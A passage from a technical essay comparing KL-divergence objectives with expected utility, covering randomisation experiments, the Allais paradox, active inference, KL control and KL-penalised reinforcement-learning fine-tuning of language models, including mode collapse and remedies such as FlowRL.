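Here r is an opponent's forecast of the outcome. The agent receives its usual utility, ln p*(o), plus the opponent's log-loss. The opponent's best forecast is q, and the agent's expected payoff is then minus its KL risk. A footballer taking penalties against a goalkeeper who studies old matches has this kind of reason to be unpredictable. The parent has no such reason, because nobody gains by guessing which child will get the ticket.

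### People who pay for a coin toss

Some people do choose to randomise when they have no opponent. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students in Los Angeles to choose between pairs of lotteries whose prizes depended on the roll of a four-sided die. In three of the ten questions, one lottery dominated the other. For example, one paid 98 tokens for certain and the other 103. In three more, one lottery was clearly better but did not dominate. The last four had no obvious winner. In one of these, the first lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces and 77 on the fourth, while the second paid 16 or 94 with equal probability.

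The students first answered each question four times, with other questions in between and no warning about the repetition. In one of the four repetitions, they could also pay one token, worth five cents, for a computer to choose between the lotteries by tossing a coin. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, after being told the questions would repeat. The students were paid for only one randomly selected round from these two parts, so they could not build up a diversified set of prizes by varying their answers.

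| Type of question | Changed answer, repeats far apart | Changed answer, repeats in a row | Paid for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lottery dominates | 6% | 0% | 4% |
| One lottery clearly better | 3% | 6% | 8% |
| No obvious winner | 90% | 70% | 24% |
| Any | 90% | 71% | 29% |

Changing moods or careless errors are a less natural explanation for different answers to the same question three times in a row than for different answers at different times. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge, however, that they cannot rule out tastes that shift from one moment to the next. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79 per cent of those who had varied their answers when a question was repeated in a row said they did so deliberately, typically to hedge. When the researchers asked other participants one of the difficult questions with prizes ten times as large, half still varied their answers.

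Near-indifference alone doesn't explain the results. Differences in expected utility predicted little of the variation in who changed their answers, and even an exactly indifferent expected-utility maximiser would not pay a token for the coin.

Later experiments confirm that people mix, but their results point to different reasons. Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) let people choose any mixture of two lotteries, and found that many chose mixtures in ways that rule out expected utility. People who mixed more also tended to vary their answers more when a choice was repeated. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the variation in answers and found that it was related to conflicts between conspicuous features of the lotteries, such as the chances of the best and worst prizes. Neither difficulty nor mental load explained the variation.

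However, Jack Adeney designed an experiment to separate the competing explanations and attributes most mixtures to noise in people's choices. Only a small proportion came from a preference for mixtures as such, which KL risk implies.

### Does KL risk describe these choices?

One defence of KL risk treats it as a description of how people behave, so that violating the axioms counts in its favour. It must then match the choices people make, and it already has difficulty with the choice between 98 and 103 tokens. Nobody in the experiment varied their answer to that question, but a planner that minimises KL risk would sometimes choose 98. To choose 98 less than 1 per cent of the time, the planner would need the five extra tokens to add more than ln 99 ≈ 4.6 nats of utility.

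Making utility proportional to money also determines the planner's answers to the difficult questions. The lottery paying 16 or 94 has an expected prize 7.25 tokens higher than the one paying 38 or 77. That difference is now worth at least 6.7 nats, so the planner would choose the other lottery at most about once in 900 choices. In the experiment, 48 per cent of students varied their answers when this question came up three times in a row. A curved utility function could bring the two lotteries closer in expected utility, but it would have to do so for each difficult question while keeping the utilities of 98 and 103 far apart.

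KL risk also gets the direction of the most famous violation of independence wrong. In the standard version of the Allais paradox, people choose between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. Independence rules out this combination, because the only change from the first pair to the second is that an 89 per cent chance of a million becomes an 89 per cent chance of nothing in both options.

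Let D be the expected-utility advantage, in nats, of the option with a chance of five million. D is the same in both pairs. In the first pair, that option has 0.380 nats more entropy, so a risk-minimising planner takes the certain million only if D is below −0.380. In the second pair, it has 0.021 nats less entropy, so the planner takes the chance of five million only if D is above 0.021. No value of D satisfies both conditions, so the planner cannot show the Allais pattern. It can show the opposite pattern, gambling in the first pair and taking the safer option in the second, because KL risk penalises certainty, whereas people overvalue it. In the Los Angeles experiment, the students who varied their answers were more likely to show the Allais pattern.

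The descriptive defence has a further cost. A theory that only describes people gives engineers no reason to build machines that follow it.

### Changing the outcomes or rejecting the axiom

Another way to defend the parent is to describe the outcomes more fully. Someone who cares about fairness may value "the elder child gets the ticket by winning a fair toss" differently from "the elder child gets the ticket because the parent chose". Schwarz argues that an outcome should include everything that matters to the agent, and that listing only material goods is not a natural starting point. With these fuller descriptions, an ordinary utility function can rank the toss above a direct choice without violating independence. It also ranks stopping after one toss above tossing again, since the first result is already fair.

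KL risk itself doesn't record whether a toss was fair or has already taken place. It can be written as expected utility only if the description of each outcome includes the predicted distribution q that led to it. The utility is then ln p*(o) − ln q(o), and its average is exactly minus the KL risk. But the same method works for any ranking of lotteries, because no two lotteries then share an outcome and the independence axiom places no constraint on the ranking.

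Mamou discusses a related argument by the philosopher John Broome that, without further limits on which preferences are rational, even transitivity constrains no one. Someone who prefers L to M, M to N and N to L can always say that "L instead of M" and "L instead of N" are different outcomes. A defender of KL risk who redescribes outcomes this way therefore has to argue that the agent really cares about the spread of outcomes. It is plausible that some parents do, but much less plausible that a passenger cares about the spread of possible seat numbers.

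The remaining option is to deny that rationality requires independence. The LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom* does so because the agents least inclined to revise their own decision rules may be ones that violate independence. It draws on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it is in. A parent who does this gives the ticket to the winner of the first toss.

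This answers the complaint about tossing again, but it lets choices depend on possibilities that can no longer happen. It also doesn't answer the dominance objection, because one can reject independence and still think that an agent should not exchange its favourite outcome for a gamble between that outcome and its least favourite. Defending the entropy term as a penalty for deliberation avoids this objection only if the term measures the agent's thinking rather than the spread of its outcomes.

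### Three meanings of risk

Discussions of whether KL risk makes an agent cautious are hard to follow because "risk" has several meanings. In active inference, it is the divergence of predictions from preferences. In statistics, the risk of a forecast or decision rule is its expected loss. Cross-entropy is the expected log-loss of p*, so a planner that minimises cross-entropy also minimises risk in this statistical sense. Economists call an agent risk-averse if it would rather have the expected value of a gamble for certain than take the gamble.

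These meanings diverge, for example, when an agent chooses between 1 unit of money for certain and a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 2. The agent's utility equals the amount of money, the possible amounts are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1.

| Measure | 1 for certain | 0 or 2, each with probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the amount | 0 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy (expected log-loss) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
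| KL risk | 1.41 | 0.71 |

Both options have the same expected amount, so a cross-entropy planner is indifferent between them and an economist would call the planner risk-neutral. KL risk is lower for the gamble by ln 2. A planner that minimises KL risk would prefer the gamble, which yields 1 on average, to any guaranteed amount below 1.69, so an economist would call this planner risk-seeking.

This risk-seeking is odd because it does not depend on the size of the stakes. An even gamble between 0.99 and 1.01 gets the same entropy bonus, ln 2, as one between 0 and 2 or one between −1,000,000 and 1,000,002.

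### Does minimising KL risk make an agent cautious?

In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) claim that minimising KL risk leads to risk-averse decisions that avoid disfavoured events. They present this as an advantage over maximising expected reward, and recommend this approach for uses such as robot-assisted surgery, where a mistake could be catastrophic.

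KL risk does penalise any chance of an outcome that p* makes very improbable, but this penalty comes from its cross-entropy term. KL risk also subtracts the entropy, which offsets part of the penalty. Suppose a surgical robot's preference distribution gives success 0.999 and catastrophe 0.001. A procedure with exactly those probabilities has a KL risk of zero, while one that never fails has a KL risk of 0.001. Cross-entropy is 0.008 for the procedure that sometimes fails and 0.001 for the one that never does.

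Da Costa and colleagues illustrate their claim with a T-shaped maze. The agent starts in the middle. One of the two top arms pays 1,000 dollars per time step and the other costs 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A cue in the bottom arm reveals this. In their account, the agent avoids the top arms on its first move because one of them would bring a loss.

KL risk gives the agent no reason to prefer the cue, so any such reason has to come from the value of information. If utility equals money, visiting a top arm has an expected utility of zero, the same as staying in the middle or going to the cue at the bottom. If p* covers states, meaning the agent's location and which arm pays, every first move leaves the same ln 2 of entropy about which arm pays, so all the KL risks are equal. If p* covers observations instead, a top arm has ln 2 more entropy than the middle, because the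 agent will see either a gain or a loss there, so its KL risk is lower than that of staying put.

The paper acknowledges that small changes to the rewards would make a reward maximiser behave like its active inference agent. Charging one dollar for staying in the middle and counting the loss as 1,001 instead of 1,000 is enough. It objects that nothing determines whether the right figure is 1,001 or 1,005. The same objection applies to the choice of β for a risk-minimising planner.

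The claim is partly right for bell-shaped preferences, such as those of the archer whose preference distribution had a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Errors with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres have a KL risk of 0.81, so an archer who minimises KL risk avoids them, but also avoids errors with a standard deviation much smaller than 10 centimetres.

Economists already have a way to represent caution, as Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, points out in reply to Da Costa and colleagues. An agent is risk-averse if its utility function is concave, so that each extra unit of money adds less utility than the last. (Control engineers also use entropic risk measures, which do penalise gambles, but the KL divergence has a different role in them.)

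Kuhn gives the example of a paraglider who must choose between two mountains separated by a chasm. The lower mountain is 1 kilometre high and the higher one 1.5 kilometres, and ending up in the chasm counts as a height of zero.

| Climb | Lower summit (1 km) | Higher summit (1.5 km) | Chasm (0 km) | Expected height | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower mountain | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.673 |
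| Higher mountain | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.673 |

With utility equal to height and β = 1, both climbs have a KL risk of 0.83. Their expected heights are equal, and so are their entropies, because entropy depends only on the probabilities. These are 0.6 and 0.4 for both climbs, although the more likely outcome is the summit in one and the chasm in the other. An agent whose utility is the square root of height has an expected utility of 0.60 for the lower mountain and 0.49 for the higher one, so it takes the safer climb.

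A cross-entropy planner with utility equal to height would be indifferent too. Either planner becomes more careful if the designer builds p* from the square root of height. Since the entropies are equal, both then choose the lower mountain. Kuhn doubts that active inference can easily allow this change, because it would let each agent have its own utility function in a theory meant to derive behaviour from physics.

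Even with a concave utility function, KL risk may not favour a completely safe option. Suppose the paraglider can also choose a hill 0.6 kilometres high and is certain to reach it. The hill's height equals the expected height of either climb, so every agent that is risk-averse in the economist's sense prefers it to both. With square-root utility, cross-entropy ranks the hill first at every β. KL risk ranks it last at β = 1, because a certain outcome has no entropy, and ranks it first only when β exceeds about 3.9.

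## KL divergence from a default distribution: deliberation, control and fine-tuning

The entropy bonus in KL risk has the same effect as a penalty for departing from uniform odds, because the KL divergence of q from the uniform distribution over n outcomes is ln n − H(q). Few agents start from uniform odds, though. Suppose an office worker who gives no thought to lunch eats in the canteen on 50 per cent of days, in the café on 40 per cent and at the market on 10 per cent. These percentages form a default distribution, p0, the distribution that would hold if the agent did not deliberate or intervene. Most practical uses of KL divergence for choosing actions penalise departures from a default like this one.

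### Expected utility minus a charge

An agent that pays for departures from its default maximises

EU(q) − (1/β) KL(q‖p0)

To see that this is KL risk in another form, multiply each default probability by the exponential of its utility and normalise:

p*(o) = p0(o) exp(βu(o)) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(o) exp(βu(o))

Then ln p*(o) = ln p0(o) + βu(o) − ln Z, and substituting this into the KL divergence from q to p* gives

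KL(q‖p*) = KL(q‖p0) − β EU(q) + ln Z

Dividing by β and rearranging,

EU(q) − (1/β) KL(q‖p0) = (1/β) ln Z − (1/β) KL(q‖p*)

Z is the same for every q, so the q that maximises the left-hand side also minimises KL risk. If the agent can choose any distribution, the best one is p* itself.

Let lunch in the canteen have utility 0, the café 1 and the market 2, with β = 1. The products p0 exp(βu) are 0.5, 1.087 and 0.739. Dividing each by their sum, 2.326, gives p* = (0.21, 0.47, 0.32).

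| Lunch plan | Expected utility | Charge | Expected utility minus charge | KL risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow habit, p0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Use p* | 1.10 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Market every day | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 | 1.15 |

Without the charge, the worker would go to the market every day.

A cross-entropy planner with this p* would eat at the café every day, because the café has the highest probability under p*. Its utility is ln p*, which includes ln p0, so habit counts as part of what the worker wants. Recovering the original utilities requires p0 as the base measure, since u(o) equals (1/β) ln [p*(o)/p0(o)] plus a constant.

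### Exponential utility and adverse environments

At the best q, the KL risk is zero and the agent's score is

V = (1/β) ln Σ p0(o) exp(βu(o))

which is 0.84 for the lunches. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, call this the certainty equivalent. It is the guaranteed utility that is worth as much to the agent as starting from p0 and paying to improve on it.

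Economists use the same formula with exponential utility. If u is an amount of money and someone's utility is exp(βu), with β positive, V is the sure amount they find as good as the lottery p0. This utility is convex, so the person is risk-seeking. With β negative, the utility is −exp(βu), which is concave, so the person is risk-averse. For β close to zero, V is approximately the mean of u plus β/2 times its variance.

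A negative β also changes the optimisation. V is then the lowest value, over all distributions q, of

EU(q) + KL(q‖p0)/|β|

A negative β corresponds to an opponent who picks q to hurt the agent but incurs a penalty for departing from the forecast p0. If the worker's lunches were a lottery outside their control, β = −1 would value it at 0.41 instead of its mean of 0.60. The opponent would shift the probabilities to (0.76, 0.22, 0.02), making the canteen more likely. As β falls towards −∞, the penalty shrinks to zero and V approaches the value of the worst outcome. An entropic risk measure, as used in finance and control engineering, is V at a negative β with its sign reversed, so that higher numbers are worse.

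Here KL divergence limits how far the imagined opponent can distort the forecast. The penalty for a gamble depends on the stakes, unlike the entropy bonus in KL risk. At β = −1, an even gamble between 0 and 2 is worth 0.57, while one between 0.99 and 1.01 is worth 0.99995. V also satisfies the independence axiom, because it ranks lotteries by the average of an exponential utility.

Ortega and Braun use one value of β for an agent's own actions and another for the outcomes its environment produces. Several standard kinds of agent are special cases of this model.

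| Agent | β for its own actions | β for the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility maximiser | ∞ | 0 |
| Risk-averse maximiser | ∞ | Negative |
| Planner for the worst case | ∞ | −∞ |
| KL control | Positive | The same positive value |

In the last row, the agent treats everything that happens as its own choice. Ortega and Braun also use a negative β for the environment to model the Ellsberg paradox, in which people avoid bets whose odds they don't know.

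### When is the charge a cost of deliberation?

On the bounded-rationality reading, KL(q‖p0)/β measures the effort of thinking. At β = 0, the agent has no time to think and acts on its default. As β grows, thinking takes less effort, and in the limit the agent always finds the best option.

Ortega and Braun derive the cost of moving from one state of knowledge to another by adapting their 2009 argument about utilities so that less probable events have higher costs. The cost of settling on an event of probability p is then −(1/β) ln p.

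Their physical illustration is a single molecule in a box at constant temperature T. A piston that confines the molecule to a fraction p of the volume does work equal to −kT ln p, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Putting a coin, a door or a train into one of two positions fixes as much information as confining the molecule to half the box, but takes more work. The effort needed per unit of information therefore depends on the device, and physics does not determine a single β for decisions.

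The identity alone cannot show that deliberation takes an agent any effort, because the same p* can come from many pairs of default and utility function. For the earlier example, p* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a uniform default means that the agent prefers A and must make an effort to concentrate probability on it. If the default equals p*, all the utilities are equal, so the agent has no preference and simply follows its habits. Both descriptions rank every action identically. Interpreting the divergence as deliberation effort therefore requires separate evidence about p0, such as what the agent does when it is rushed or distracted.

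Effort must also grow with the logarithm of improbability. This holds for a search in which each question rules out half of the remaining options, where finding one among 1,000 takes about ten questions, but not for someone who waits for the right idea to turn up. Suppose the worker thinks of places at random, according to habit, until the market comes up. If the market has a default probability of one in ten, this takes ten suggestions on average, and if the probability is one in 1,000, it takes 1,000. The work grows a hundredfold, but the KL penalty, at β = 1, only triples, from 2.3 to 6.9 nats.

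Ortega and Braun nevertheless use random search as a model to explain β. A decision-maker draws numbered balls from an urn, with replacement, and keeps the highest number so far. More draws give a better result, but each one helps less than the last. In their example, with numbers from 1 to 10 and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, it is best to stop after 35 draws.

They interpret β as the number of draws and prove that, as β grows, the distribution of the best draw and the distribution given by the exponential formula approach each other exponentially fast. But both concentrate on the best option in that limit, so they would approach each other even if they differed greatly at smaller β. They do differ when there are few draws. The best of three suggestions drawn from the worker's habits is the market 27 per cent of the time, whereas the exponential formula with β = 3 gives the market a probability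 of 83 per cent.

An agent that worked out the best trade-off between utility and thinking would have to solve a harder problem than the one it was trying to save effort on, which starts a regress. Ortega and Braun answer that the agent doesn't reason about its limits but searches until its resources run out, and that the formula is an observer's description of the result. They don't work out how the KL divergence in their formula relates to the time and memory that algorithms use, and leave that to later work.

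### Kuhn's bridge to active inference

Kuhn uses bounded rationality to connect expected utility with active inference. The agent maximises expected utility but can shift the probabilities of future states only a limited distance, measured by KL divergence, from a prior P(s|a). Within that limit, the best distribution is proportional to P(s|a) exp(βu(s)). Kuhn makes this the agent's preference distribution, assumes that it is the same for every action, and substitutes it back into the objective. This gives KL risk, which is the whole active-inference score for an agent that can see the state of the world. When the state is hidden, the two objectives differ by an entropy term.

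The assumption that preferences don't depend on the action matters a great deal, because P(s|a) does depend on the action. If each action keeps its own prior, it also has its own Z. The best q for each action then has zero divergence from its target, so the actions differ only in their certainty equivalents.

In Kuhn's paraglider example, the two climbs have the same KL risk, 0.83, when utility equals height and β = 1. If each climb's own forecast is the default instead, the certainty equivalents are 0.71 for the lower mountain and 0.87 for the higher one, so the paraglider takes the more dangerous climb. With β = −1, they are 0.48 and 0.37, so the paraglider takes the safer one. KL risk requires a single default for all actions, so it penalizes the agent whenever its outcomes differ from that default, even if the difference required no deliberation.

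### KL control: charging for outcomes or for actions

KL control applies the identity to systems that move by themselves. The default is the system's passive dynamics, or how it would move without intervention, and the objective penalises the controller for changing the probabilities of those movements. Emanuel Todorov introduced this class of problems in 2007. In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009), Kappen, Gómez and Opper rewrote it as minimising a KL divergence, so they could find approximate controls with methods for probabilistic inference. They tried this on a block-stacking task and a cooperative game that were too large for exact calculation.

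Suppose a canoe drifts down a river that forks twice, and at each fork the current is equally likely to take it left or right. Going right twice leads to a village. Reaching the village has utility 2, the other three destinations have utility 0, and β = 1. To plan, the paddler gives each destination the weight exp(βu), which is 7.39 for the village and 1 elsewhere, and then works backwards, averaging the weights at each fork using the default odds. The right-hand branch after the first fork has weight (7.39 + 1)/2 = 4.19, and the left-hand branch has weight 1.

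The best probabilities at each fork are the default probabilities multiplied by these weights and normalised. The canoe should go right with probability 4.19/5.19 = 0.81 at the first fork and 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 at the second. It then reaches the village 71 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent. Ordinary planning takes a maximum over actions at every step, but this calculation uses only averages, so a large problem becomes a system of linear equations.

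The simplification depends on the paddler being able to set the odds at every fork. According to *Optimal Control via Combined Inference and Numerical Optimization* (2021), the central assumption of KL control is that all the randomness enters through the control input. A paddler who can work against an unpredictable current nearly meets this assumption. The method doesn't apply to a gambler at a roulette wheel, because the gambler can't change the odds.

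*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) classifies objectives by the target from which they measure divergence. Each target multiplies the exponential of reward by another factor, and that factor determines what the objective penalizes.

| Objective | Exponential of reward multiplied by | The agent pays for |
|---|---|---|
| KL control | Nothing | Predictable outcomes |
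| KL-regularised control | Passive dynamics | Outcomes that differ from passive ones |
| Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning | Actual dynamics and a default for actions | Actions that differ from the default |
| Expected reward | The agent's own predicted distribution | Nothing |

The labels are approximate. Hafner and colleagues associate the first objective with Kappen and the second with Todorov, but Kappen and colleagues started from Todorov's problems. The target in the last row changes with the agent's plan, so it is not a fixed preference distribution. This change cancels the entropy term.

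The charge on actions leaves the randomness of the world alone. If P(o|a) describes how the world responds to an action, it appears in both the prediction and the target and cancels. The best probability of each action is then proportional to

p0(a) exp(β EU(a))

For the rail passenger who didn't care about seats, KL risk over arrivals and seat numbers favoured a late train with random seating over a punctual train that always assigned seat 12. Suppose instead that the passenger is penalised only for deviating from a habit of taking each train half the time. With the same preferences for punctuality and β = 1, they take the punctual train 80 per cent of the time, however many seats it has. A penalty on actions can therefore represent the effort of choosing without also rewarding an unpredictable environment. If the agent also adjusts P(o|a), as though it could choose the outcome of each action,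 its plans become over-optimistic.

### Fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty

A language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow a prompt. After training it to predict text, developers often fine-tune it by reinforcement learning, using rewards from a model of human ratings or from an automatic check of the answer. A penalty keeps the new model π close to the original, π0. With a penalty weight λ, training maximises

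average reward − λ KL(π‖π0)

This is the default-distribution objective with λ = 1/β, so the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to π0 exp(reward/λ). When the model writes a single answer, the text is both the action and the outcome, so the penalty is the same whether it applies to actions or outcomes.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpreted the original model as a prior and the reward as evidence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) likewise describes the optimum as the original model updated to account for the reward. Training then approximates a distribution of good answers rather than looking for a single best one, though it may stop well short of the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) noted that an explicit penalty often made little difference compared with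 stopping early once the model had moved a set distance from the original.

In practice, fine-tuned models often produce much less varied answers than the originals. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace this to the target. For any two answers y₁ and y₂ with rewards r₁ and r₂, the optimum satisfies

ln [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = ln [π0(y₁)/π0(y₂)] + (r₁ − r₂)/λ

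Developers commonly set λ as low as 0.001. If the original model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one becomes e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, a factor of more than 10⁴³. If the rewards are equal, as they are for any two correct answers under a pass-or-fail check, their relative probabilities don't change at any λ, so an answer that was unusual among correct answers stays unusual among them.

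When one answer is more familiar to the original model and another has a higher reward, λ determines which one the trained policy favors. In one simulation, the original model gave log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 to answers with rewards of 0.75 and 1, respectively. The formula predicts that the two answers become equally likely at λ = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The trained policy switched from the familiar answer to the better one between λ = 0.15 and λ = 0.10.

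GX-Chen and colleagues then trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. At several penalty weights, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model produced more often. The optimum keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so the formula explains why training didn't even out the proportions, but not why one number disappeared. Unless the original ratio was already extreme, these runs overshot the optimum.

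Their remedy changes the rewards. Among answers good enough to pass a threshold, it takes the one that the original model finds most likely, z, and gives every other good answer y the reward

r(z) + λ [ln π0(z) − ln π0(y)]

Substituting this into the formula cancels the original model's preferences, so all good answers have the same probability in the target. Many runs then produced 1s and 2s about equally often. On creative questions, the average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.88 under a standard method to between 4.14 and 4.62, and scores from a separate reward model rose too. A measure of how much the answers differed in meaning barely changed and stayed below the original model's.

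### Is the target or the training at fault?

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite diagnosis in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*. Their preferred target removes the wrong answers from the original model's distribution and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. This target is the limit of the KL-penalised optimum as λ approaches zero. They regard it as sound and blame the loss of variety on the reverse divergence, KL(π‖p*), which penalises a model heavily for producing bad answers but only lightly for omitting good ones.

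They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and tested it on 200 unseen problems. They measured the chance that a single attempt succeeds and the chance that at least one of 256 does. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, did much better than the original model on single attempts, but the original was ahead by the time each model had 16 attempts per problem. The model trained with a divergence close to the forward one, KL(p*‖π), solved the most problems in 256 attempts and still beat the original on single attempts.

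By default, however, the reinforcement-learning methods in this comparison had no KL penalty. With any positive λ, the optimum keeps the original proportions among correct proofs. With λ = 0, every distribution over correct proofs is optimal, including one that always repeats the same proof. The objective is then plain expected utility, which, like a cross-entropy planner, doesn't distinguish between equally good outcomes. Without a penalty, GRPO gave 16 identical answers to one problem. When Kruszewski and colleagues added a penalty with λ = 0.1, GRPO kept far more of the original model's coverage but did somewhat worse on single attempts.

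*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports the same trade-off. Without a penalty, variety keeps falling. A penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy, especially when the original model gives a valid step little probability. Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, likewise argue that the penalty stabilises training but keeps the model close to what it could already do.

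The two diagnoses are compatible, because the direction of the divergence matters only when a model does not reach its target, and there is evidence that this happens. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) trained a model that initially answered database questions in five styles. After GRPO with a reverse KL penalty, most of its answers were in one style, whereas a forward penalty preserved much more of the variety. If the styles were equally likely to be correct, the reverse-penalty optimum would have kept all five in their original proportions. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes such losses to the way probabilities change when training maximises expected reward, not just to weak penalties or too little exploration.

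### Matching a distribution of rewards

Another response is to train the model explicitly to match a distribution. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, present this as an alternative to maximising reward. Their basic loss is

[ln Z + ln π(y) − βr(y) − ln π0(y)]²

where a small neural network learns Z. The loss is zero for every answer exactly when π is proportional to π0 exp(βr), which is also the optimum under a KL penalty. The target therefore isn't new. What differs from ordinary KL-penalised training is the loss, the strength of the reward and the treatment of long answers.

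They compared the method with GRPO and PPO, another standard algorithm, on six mathematics benchmarks, sampling 16 answers to each question.

| Method | Average accuracy, 7 billion parameters | Average accuracy, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| PPO | 32.0% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 48.4% |

A language model rated the variety of the solutions and gave FlowRL nearly twice PPO's score. But with the larger model, PPO was ahead on two of the six benchmarks.

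The improvement is hard to credit to distribution matching alone. FlowRL reuses answers from slightly older versions of the model and reweights them to correct for the mismatch. Without this correction, the smaller model's average fell from 35.6 to 26.7 per cent, below both PPO and GRPO. The final version also divides the log-probabilities by the answer's length, so its target is no longer the simple one above. For its loss to be zero, ln π(y) − ln π0(y) would have to equal the answer's length times (βr(y) − ln Z), so the same reward changes the probability of a long answer much more than that of a short one.

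Later work has revised the method. *GFlowRL* (2026) found that the learned Z was unstable when trained together with a very large model, and instead estimates Z from a group of sampled answers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that FlowRL still minimises the reverse divergence and so can concentrate on a few kinds of answer.

Variety can also be useful without being part of the target. Suppose exactly one of two strategies will prove a theorem, the first with probability 0.6 and the second with 0.4, and a model may make two independent attempts. Always using the first strategy succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Using the first with probability 0.6 and the second with 0.4 on each attempt succeeds 76 per cent of the time, the highest rate possible when both attempts use the same probabilities. An agent that maximises expected utility would choose this mixture if its utility depended on whether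 at least one attempt succeeded. Some of the methods that Kruszewski and colleagues tested reward groups of attempts in this way, and one of them solved more problems in 256 attempts than the original model while doing about as well on single attempts.

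## Hidden states: noise, information gain and expected free energy

An observation can be hard to predict because it is random or because it depends on something the agent doesn't know. A patient may be as uncertain about the result of a blood test as about a coin toss, but only the test reveals anything about the patient's health. KL risk subtracts the entropy of the observation in both cases, so it rewards the toss as much as the test. Active inference scores plans by expected free energy, which rewards only the test.

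### Splitting entropy into noise and information

Let s be a hidden state, a fact about the world that affects observations but that the agent cannot see directly. The agent's model gives the probability q(s|a) of each state under action a and the probability q(o|s) of each observation in that state. Summing over states gives the predicted distribution:

q(o|a) = Σ q(s|a) q(o|s)

Ambiguity, H(o|s), is the average entropy that the observation would still have if the agent knew the state. Information gain, I(o;s), is the average KL divergence of the agent's beliefs about the state after the observation from its beliefs before:

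I(o;s) = Σ q(o|a) KL(q(s|o,a)‖q(s|a))

By Bayes' rule, q(o|s)/q(o|a) = q(s|o,a)/q(s|a). Taking logarithms and averaging over states and observations gives H(o) − H(o|s) on the left and I(o;s) on the right. The entropy of the prediction, H(o), is therefore the sum of ambiguity and information gain:

H(o) = H(o|s) + I(o;s)

Expected free energy, G, is KL risk plus ambiguity. Since KL risk is cross-entropy minus entropy,

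G = KL(q‖p*) + H(o|s)

= H(q, p*) − H(o) + H(o|s)

= H(q, p*) − I(o;s)

The three objectives therefore differ only in what they subtract from cross-entropy.

| Objective, to minimise | In terms of cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy |
| KL risk | Cross-entropy − ambiguity − information gain |
| Expected free energy | Cross-entropy − information gain |

Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in the left or the right locker, and a courier can look at one of three lamps. The constant lamp is always green. The random lamp is green or red with equal probability, wherever the parcel is. The informative lamp is green if the parcel is on the left and red if it is on the right. The courier likes the two colours equally, so p* = (0.5, 0.5).

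| Lamp | Ambiguity | Information gain | Cross-entropy | KL risk | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 2 |
| Random | ln 2 | 0 | ln 2 | 0 | ln 2 |
| Informative | 0 | ln 2 | ln 2 | 0 | 0 |

Cross-entropy is the same for every lamp because the courier doesn't care about colours. KL risk ranks the random and informative lamps joint first, and only expected free energy ranks the informative one first on its own. If the informative lamp showed the wrong colour 10 per cent of the time, its KL risk would still be zero, but its expected free energy would rise to 0.33.

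Minimising KL risk can even mean choosing noise over information. If the parcel is on the left with probability 0.8, the informative lamp is green 80 per cent of the time and has a KL risk of 0.19. The random lamp still matches p* exactly, so its KL risk is zero.

Whether randomness counts as noise depends on which facts the model treats as hidden states. The rail passenger who didn't care about seat numbers preferred a late train with random seating when minimising KL risk. Suppose the passenger minimises expected free energy instead. If they model the seat allocation as pure noise, the late train scores 6.21 and the punctual train, which always assigns seat 12, scores 4.83, so they take the punctual train. If they model the seat as a hidden state that the ticket reveals, they gain 4.61 nats of information from taking the late train. This lowers its score to 1.61, so they take it.

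When the hidden state completely determines the observation, ambiguity is zero and expected free energy equals KL risk. Expected free energy then rewards unpredictable outcomes just as KL risk does, even if nobody has any use for the information.

### Do divergence objectives produce information-seeking?

Millidge and colleagues, who divide objectives into evidence objectives (cross-entropy) and divergence objectives (KL risk), claim that information-seeking exploration requires a divergence objective. Their argument rests on a valid identity:

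KL(q‖p*) = Σ q(s|a) KL(q(o|s)‖p*) − I(o;s)

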